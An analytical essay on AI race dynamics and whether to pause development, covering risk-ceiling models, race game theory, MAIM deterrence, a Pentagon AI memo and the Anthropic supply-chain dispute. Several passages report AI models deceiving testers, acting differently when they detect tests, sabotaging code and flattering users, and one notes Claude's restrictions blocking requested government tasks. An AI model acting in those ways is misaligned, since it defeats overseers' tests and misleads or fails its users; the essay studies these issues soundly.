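Most of these calculations assume that AI gets safer while we wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how quickly safety research works. Gan's hypothetical regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe will never go above a fixed monthly ceiling and that, to keep a rival from taking the lead, no advance will arrive more than a year late. The regulated laboratory has to divide its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and doing safety research.

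Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the laboratory needs 18 months to go from AI that can do all of its programming to AI that beats the top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if they use all the laboratory's computing power, so the work takes about 17 months. They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year.

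That seems comfortable, but it depends on the guess about how productive the research is. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings will take more than 30 months and no rule can satisfy both promises.

One plan that can work is "learn, then replay". The laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then repeats its original path of development. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so the same path takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety work. This keeps both promises if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

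Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt that the end of development is the best time to pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout, an early pause is best because what researchers learn protects every later model. Waiting until the last few months can even increase the risk, since the laboratory would be running a very dangerous model while looking for ways to control it. A later pause does better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early on becomes obsolete. Even then, the best time to start is about nine months in, halfway through development, and the chance of catastrophe is only slightly lower, at 27% instead of 30%.

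These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and aren't measurements, as Gan makes clear. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. On these figures, a pause helps mainly through the work people do during it. If the laboratory stopped improving its models but gave all its computing power to customers, its researchers would learn at only half the usual speed. Anyone who asks for a delay should therefore say what work it is for. Dismissing delay as useless also depends on an untested claim about safety research.

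### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Every percentage here is a judgement, but the calculations can still show which judgements matter. In the ten-year example, if the risk today is below 7.5%, waiting can't benefit people now alive overall, even if it removes the risk completely, because more of them would die in the meantime than waiting would save. If the risk today is 40%, waiting benefits them if it lowers the risk below about 35%. An exact figure isn't necessary, but it matters a great deal whether the risk is nearer 2% or 40%, and experts differ by at least that much.

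Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Häggström (2025) calculates in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If 10¹⁶ future people count as well, the figure rises to 10 billion, more than the number of people now alive. With larger estimates of the future population, even crossing the street could look unacceptable, since it might start an unlikely chain of events that ends in disaster. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but does not base his case on this kind of multiplication. The problem is a good reason to distrust arguments that rely on a millionth of a percentage point, but not a reason to ignore a risk of 10%.

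Better evidence about whether a system is safe would help more than refining the calculation. In another version of his model, Bostrom lets engineers test the finished system repeatedly and launch it once the results look good enough. The tests can justify launching earlier or later, and on average people do better than with a fixed launch date. However, he assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail the tests. Häggström argues that a system able to deceive its testers could pass anyway, so we can trust the tests only if we already know that it won't deceive us. His objection has some empirical support, since some models already behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

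### Whether a few people may choose for everyone

It may be wrong to take even a good gamble with other people's lives. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström complains that the heads of AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

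The taxi is a poor guide to how much risk is reasonable, because the benefits of superintelligence could be far greater than saving five minutes, but it is a better guide to who should decide. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter", and gives his own as 2%. Someone else's might be zero or 20%, and nobody can build a superintelligence that endangers only the people who accept the risk. The risk also accumulates if the gamble is repeated. If companies applied a 2% limit to each new model separately, 35 releases at the limit would leave humanity with less than an even chance of surviving.

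People differ in their interests as well as in their willingness to take risks. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly an even chance of living another ten years, so in the ten-year example she would have a 90% chance of surviving if we build now and less than 50% if we wait. A healthy 20-year-old would almost certainly live through the wait and should prefer the lower risk. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. But these people are generally not the ones making the decision. Binder notes that selfish actors who want to survive should accept more risk than would be good for humanity, which is worrying if a few executives get to choose.

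Medicine usually handles such choices through informed consent, but Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent won't work for superintelligence. One person could block it forever, and the same rule would have stopped much of the progress that made people richer and healthier. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which voters understand the risk. Such elections would be extremely hard to organise, and they would still leave a minority facing a danger they had voted against.

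Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. When LessWrong readers raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. This is a fair defence of the research, but the comparison with surgery implies more than the research supports, because a patient who agrees to a risky operation doesn't force anyone else to have it. Since a ban would also harm people who never agreed to it, there is a strong reason to let the public decide and only a weak one to trust whichever company develops advanced AI first.

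## The argument that rivals make slowing down impossible

Voters who chose to wait could bind only their own country, so many people who want speed argue that waiting is pointless while a rival keeps building. They believe that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it decisive military power, and that a hostile state will build it if their own country doesn't. On this view, caution at home can't prevent superintelligence and only changes who gets it first. De Garis predicted that military rivalry would drive AI forward, but these advocates also use it as a reason to hurry.

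Most people who put safety first accept that rivals create real pressure to move fast. They call this race dynamics, where rivals take fewer precautions because each fears the other will get there first. They disagree with accelerationists about whether a country does better by giving in to that pressure.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to align AI smarter than its supervisors, until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that has reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington.

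In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares the effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. He expects such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

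He thinks China could catch up by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. A dictator with superintelligence could then command robot soldiers and police that never disobey, which would remove the threat of coups and revolts.

The Gulf War shows what an army can do with superior weapons. A country that leads in AI still has to build such weapons, and a rival with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have, could threaten it in the meantime.

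Aschenbrenner also cares about safety, which makes his argument better than a simple call for speed. He thinks the United States may need to stop for six months at a critical moment to check that it can trust its systems, and that only a country with a comfortable lead could do this. He considers a two-year lead enough, while a lead of two months would leave no margin. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break it and gain a decisive advantage within months. He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win.

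This plan is most dangerous just before the offer. A government that expects to lose everything has good reason to attack while it still can, and Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous".

### Which of his forecasts have held

Aschenbrenner's most accurate forecasts have been about technology. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) credits him with predicting models that spend much longer thinking about a problem, four months before OpenAI released one, and with seeing early that electricity supply would hold back American data centres.

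He was also roughly right about AI investment. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another chapter, he estimated it at $150 billion worldwide in 2024 and expected it to about double each year, which implies $300 billion for 2025. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) puts that year's revenue from AI infrastructure, a slightly different measure, at $337 billion. But S&P expects the market to pass $1 trillion a year by the end of the decade, far below the roughly $8 trillion of investment Aschenbrenner expected for 2030.

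He thought a big technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. According to a scorecard published that June, *Situational Awareness* (2026), revenue was well behind this. Anthropic has since reported $17 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $68 billion, so revenue may still reach his figure, but later than he expected.

According to the scorecard, Aschenbrenner's one clear mistake was to expect open models, whose weights anyone can download, to fade. In June the best of them were three to six months behind the leading private ones. One commenter correctly replied that the most powerful models are still private. But Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the laboratories to keep their work from China. If China can build or download something almost as good a few months later, secrecy only delays China.

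His political forecasts have been the least accurate so far. In *The Project* he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building AGI, with the leading laboratories merging "voluntarily" and Congress spending trillions. None of this has happened, although the deadline hasn't passed. He also expected the government to guard its lead over China, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China some of its more powerful chips in return for 25% of the revenue.

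Good forecasts about data centres don't tell us much about war, and nobody has tested the claim that a lead of a year or two would be decisive. The whole argument depends on that claim, and on the winner being able to control what it has built. Aschenbrenner thought alignment was difficult but solvable. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says this is probably the claim that has aged worst, because researchers have found models deceiving their trainers and sabotaging code.

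### Three versions of the game

Suppose two states each choose between going slowly and racing. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is for one state, under three assumptions about how dangerous racing is.

| Outcome | No shared danger | Some shared danger | Severe danger if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| You race alone | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| You are left behind | 1 | 1 | 1 |
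| Both race | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With no shared danger, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, 2 instead of 1 if it races), so both race and each gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between people and AIs, and supporters of racing usually have this game in mind.

With some shared danger, a state should go slowly if its rival does, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. It should still race if its rival races, because it gets 1.5 instead of 1. Each state's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, going slowly is better if the rival is more than 50% likely to go slowly too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

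If danger cuts each state's payoff to 0.5 when both race, going slowly is always best. Even a state certain that its rival will race does better by going slowly, because it gets 1 instead of 0.5.

The dispute about racing is largely about which of these games the United States and China are in. The third game is less likely than it looks, because a rival that races alone could lose control of its system, which could then kill everybody, including people in the country that didn't race. If that possibility lowered the value of being left behind to 0.4, racing would again be the better reply to a rival that races. Going slowly is therefore best whatever the rival does only if a second racer adds a lot to the danger the first has already created.

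A model's assumptions can also guarantee the conclusion that countries won't slow down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every country cuts safety to the minimum. Some defence ministries may think of security this way, but the formula doesn't account for dangers that AI poses to everyone.

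*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a more detailed race between players who always develop AI safely or always unsafely. Two safe players get 59 each, while an unsafe player who beats a safe one gets 121.6 if there is no disaster. Because the gain from unsafe development is so large, mutual safety is stable only if the maximum chance of disaster is at least 52%. Above 92%, it is the only stable outcome. Between the two figures, the players could settle on either safe or unsafe development. However, the safe player in this game loses nothing when the unsafe one has a disaster, whereas extinction would harm both.

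### Why more rivals and more information can raise the danger

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; if it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

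A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if somebody else does. The letter *e* stands for enmity. When it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

safety = μ / (e × n)

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. More teams mean less safety. A team that drops a few precautions gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has, but it suffers for the added risk only if it would have won anyway. With more rivals, that is less likely.

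Here are the chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because it lets teams see when a race is close. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 takes only a tenth of the possible precautions, because if it took more, the second team would gain by taking fewer and overtaking it. Teams without this information can't tell when a race is close, so they can't react in this way.

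This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a bigger lead makes the leader safer, but it also suggests that making rivals less hostile would reduce the danger. If two fully informed teams were half as hostile, the chance of disaster would fall from 42% to 23% without either team getting further ahead.

The result about information isn't an argument against states inspecting each other's laboratories, because the teams in this model can respond to what they learn only by changing their own precautions, and they can't agree to slow down together. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, a state that can see its rival going slowly has a reason to do the same.

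Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risks. When capability matters a lot, adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win, and the danger falls slightly. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied a contest that threatens everyone's survival if activity passes an unknown threshold, and found that extra players reduce recklessness. In that model, the danger comes mainly from having at least two competitors, which the United States and China already are.

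### Races between companies

Much of the hurry comes from competition inside the United States. The best public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each company's closest rivals are American. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, their race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, as full-speed development does in Gan's paper on risk ceilings. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, the laboratories take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

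One laboratory's restraint achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. In the model, an agreement on safety without a speed limit doesn't slow them at all. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't address how fast they develop AI.

The 18 months is again an assumption from the AI Futures Project, but the comparison shows how far a domestic rule could go before foreign rivals became a problem. The safer path takes 51 months longer, and the AI Futures Project thinks the closest foreign rival could catch up in about a year if the leader stopped. The United States could slow its own companies somewhat with a common rule, but to slow them by 51 months it would need China to slow down too.

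Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Aschenbrenner advises the opposite, keeping everything secret. Real laboratories would keep some research private, though, and anything they published would also reach foreign competitors.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a bad idea even for the likely winner. For most of the argument, they accept that AGI could give a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.

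Alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. The winner could still misuse an obedient system, and a rival that expected to lose could start a preventive war. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because much of it tests whether models are dangerous, and the results do little good if competition keeps a country from stopping when a model fails a test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

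Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race would bring dominance. Dominance may require a large lead, and rivals can prevent that by stealing a model's weights, training their own systems on its answers or sabotaging its data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might gain a large enough lead before anyone could do this. But the faster the AI improved, the less likely the leader would be to keep control of it.

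The analysis starts with a prisoner's dilemma and then adjusts the payoffs. The risks lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, doubts about the prize lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the benefits of cooperation raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. These changes turn the game into a trust dilemma, in which each side does better by holding back if the other does too.

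The last of these changes is the hardest to defend, because it assumes that cooperation would work, and supporters of racing mostly think it wouldn't. The payoff for being left behind also stays at 0 throughout, so a state that is sure its rival will race should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do in that case, because they think no rival is certain to race whatever happens. That's reasonable, but a state still has to act on how likely its rival is to race. If we take their final numbers literally, which they advise against, going slowly is better when the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same.

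In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the related criticism that the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country dominate its rivals, those rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is finished, and a system that powerful would also be very hard to control. This is a good reply to someone who thinks superintelligence would be all-powerful and hasn't considered who would control it. It is less effective against Aschenbrenner, who agrees that superintelligence would bring dominance but expects engineers to solve alignment.

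### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks has proposed deterrence as an alternative to racing. He calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would secretly sabotage the project or hack it, and would bomb the data centres as a last resort. States that all expected this response would gain nothing by trying.

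This approach is attractive because it doesn't require states to trust each other. If sabotage makes racing alone worth less to a state than going slowly together, the states no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's fear of attacks on data centres also suggests that states would have a motive to carry out a threat of sabotage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM could buy time but probably wouldn't last. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. If security improved until sabotage and hacking no longer worked, missiles would be the only threat left. States would also have to agree on which projects are too dangerous. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a superintelligence was being trained there, and the other side might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

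MAIM is seriously different from nuclear deterrence. A state can wait for a nuclear attack before it retaliates, but under MAIM it has to strike before its rival builds superintelligence, based on a guess about how close the rival is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence entirely, because a race could also lead to nuclear war. AI might help one side find the other's submarines, or leave leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Neither they nor anyone else can currently say which danger is greater.

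### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese models are close behind American ones. In December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with public weights, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes models that American companies haven't released, so the real gap is probably larger. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, according to Gan.

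The gap in computing capacity looks much wider. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the biggest clusters grow about threefold each year, as Aschenbrenner expected, the Horinger site is more than two years behind. This compares single sites rather than whole countries, but it makes the three-month gap between models surprising. Chinese developers have improved their algorithms, and there are credible allegations that some trained their models on the answers of American ones, which can keep China close to the leader but won't put it ahead.

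Chips are the main reason for the computing gap. Aschenbrenner thought China could make good enough chips in large numbers, and that electricity would decide who built the biggest clusters. China has plenty of electricity, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models, but this doesn't show that China can do without Nvidia, because serving customers is easier than training a leading model.

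A lead of four to eight months is well short of comfortable by Aschenbrenner's standard, but it still allows some caution. If China would need about a year to catch up with an America that had stopped, a six-month safety pause wouldn't change who wins, although it would use up much of the lead and probably couldn't be repeated soon.

### Whether China is racing

It is much less clear that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the idea. They add that talent still moves between countries and that many leading models have public weights, both of which would be odd in a real race for world domination.

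Some later evidence fits this view. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, which let American rivals use its best work for free. China's government also discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Trump had agreed to sell, apparently to protect Huawei. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its survival within a few years would probably have taken the chips.

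Other evidence suggests that China increasingly treats AI as strategic. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, although the draft exempts anything already public. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship model private, but its motive may have been commercial. Companies can also race each other without a government plan.

China isn't racing yet, which is consistent with Aschenbrenner's prediction that its leaders would mobilise once they understood what AGI meant. They may still do so. But if they haven't decided, American policy could influence their choice. The US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and the Pentagon is also pushing for speed. A Chinese official who reads this could reasonably conclude that the United States won't slow down, whatever China does. In a trust dilemma, that belief is enough to make racing the better choice,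 even if neither government wanted a race.

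## Military AI in the United States and the case for speed

American officials put the case for speed into formal military policy on 9 January 2026. In a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins".

Hegseth's reasoning is close to Andreessen's and Beff's, although he cites neither. Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", he argues that small competing teams made American AI companies successful and that the armed forces should copy this approach. He wants soldiers to get new tools early, report problems within days, and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He also puts the burden of proof on people who hold back, and sets no matching requirement for people who want to go ahead. Anyone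 who denies the Pentagon's AI office data it has requested has seven days to justify the refusal, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

### What Hegseth ordered

The memo sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technologists to try out ways of fighting with and against AI.
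- Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- Ender's Foundry speeds up simulations of AI-enabled warfare.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is about deterrence, which Hegseth wants to base on "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". He doesn't explain the phrase.
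- GenAI.mil gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents builds AI agents for office work.

Hegseth also wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Many people will have used a model during those weeks and found some of its faults, which makes the deadline less reckless than it sounds. Users noticed within days that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was flattering them. But the public doesn't use chatbots to choose targets, so it is unlikely to find the faults that matter most in war.

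A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that aren't in a statute, and many military safeguards are only policy. A 2023 Pentagon directive, for example, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to pass realistic tests. Hegseth doesn't mention this directive, and the board may never act on it, but his wording seems to allow a waiver. He also orders officials to eliminate "blockers" to test and evaluation, among other things. This could mean doing tests sooner or doing fewer of them, which would have very different effects on safety.

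Finally, AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Hegseth wants models without "usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work.

### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth writes in the memo that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He never defines alignment. Elsewhere he uses "align" for offices and policies, as when he orders that existing AI guidance align with his directives. He may therefore be making only an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy, that people should act before every office agrees.

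But in a document about AI, most specialists would read the word in its technical sense. Hegseth's rule would then mean that it's better to use a model that sometimes does something its users didn't intend than to wait for a more reliable one. Whether that's true depends on the job. If a model drafts supply orders, someone can check them, and a mistake may only delay a delivery. A mistake by an agent that helps to plan strikes can kill people before anyone notices it. Commanders have always used imperfect equipment, but they don't normally accept the same failure rate in a printer and a missile, and Hegseth's rule doesn't make that distinction.

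The memo is about the military adopting models that companies have already released. It never mentions superintelligence, so even on the technical reading, the sentence isn't an argument for building it. Someone could consistently want the army to adopt today's models within a month and want nobody to build superintelligence for decades. Military adoption and superintelligence are connected mainly through money, since a department that insists on the newest models rewards the companies that produce them fastest.

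### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a public fight with Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the fight began. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

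That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

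At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

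Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The formal designation followed on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) notes that it was the first of its kind against an American company.

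Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government was relying on two laws. Lin temporarily blocked one designation. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

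According to news reports from around the same time, cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had just declared Anthropic's products a danger to its systems.

The ban affected contractors most in July, when the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors on 9 July to report all use of Anthropic products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September, almost a month before the Pentagon's own deadline (Breaking Defense (2026)). The Air Force reversed the order about a month later, but the wider ban remained. Mayer Brown found that offices within the same agency were asking contractors to certify different things.

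On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally. A week later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

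The D.C. Circuit then ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in November.

### Why two courts disagreed

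The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. The summary below of the appeal ruling draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law covering national security systems | A broader 2018 law on supply chain security |
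| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

They do disagree about one important question of fact, namely why the government acted. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote "I think we are very close here." This is hard to explain if Michael really feared sabotage, but easier if the designation was meant to pressure the company.

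### The reasons on each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier shouldn't be able to start a debate about its terms in the middle of an operation. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits if officials called to ask in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

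The Pentagon also said it didn't want the uses Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little. But they would have let the company help decide unclear cases, such as whether a drone that picks its own target after a human launches it counts as autonomous. Allowing only lawful uses is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because no federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and agencies can legally buy a lot of personal data about Americans that AI could combine.

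The claim that Anthropic might sabotage the military is much weaker. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government didn't rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". That's true, but it applies equally to every company that could replace Anthropic.

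*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The incident that government lawyers repeatedly raised before Lin involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The government's lawyers made an argument that someone with a safety-first position could also make. They told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. In Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one appeals judge calls the model "unpredictable" and another calls it "a fundamental black box". If they're right, there is reason to be careful with every supplier's models, which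 is hard to do under a policy of deploying new ones within 30 days.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and the Pentagon could have switched to one with no such limits just by declining to buy Claude. Labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk went much further. In March, former officials including Michael Hayden, who once ran the CIA, wrote that the power to apply that label exists to keep out companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow" (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That could harm the military too, because a supplier that discovers its model is unreliable for some task would have a reason to keep quiet.

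None of this makes Amodei the right person to set military policy. The majority held that the President and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", and voters can at least remove a president. But an elected government with the final say can still make a bad decision about a model's reliability, and the company that trained the model usually knows more about how it fails.

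### Alex Karp's argument

Alex Karp runs Palantir, the company that built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence. He has made the best-known case that technology companies have a duty to help the military. In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times* and in *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book with Nicholas Zamiska, he argues that Silicon Valley grew out of government research and then put its talent into shopping, advertising and social media. He says that free countries need military strength to survive, that this strength will depend on software in this century, and that rivals won't stop to debate whether AI weapons are a good idea. He compares the situation to the one facing the builders of the atomic bomb, and thinks engineers should go ahead despite their doubts.

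This argument is partly persuasive. Engineers who enjoy a country's protection have some reason to help defend it, and a boycott by the most scrupulous companies would leave the work to others. When Google's staff protested in 2018 against the company's work on an early version of Maven, it let its contract expire, and the programme continued without Google.

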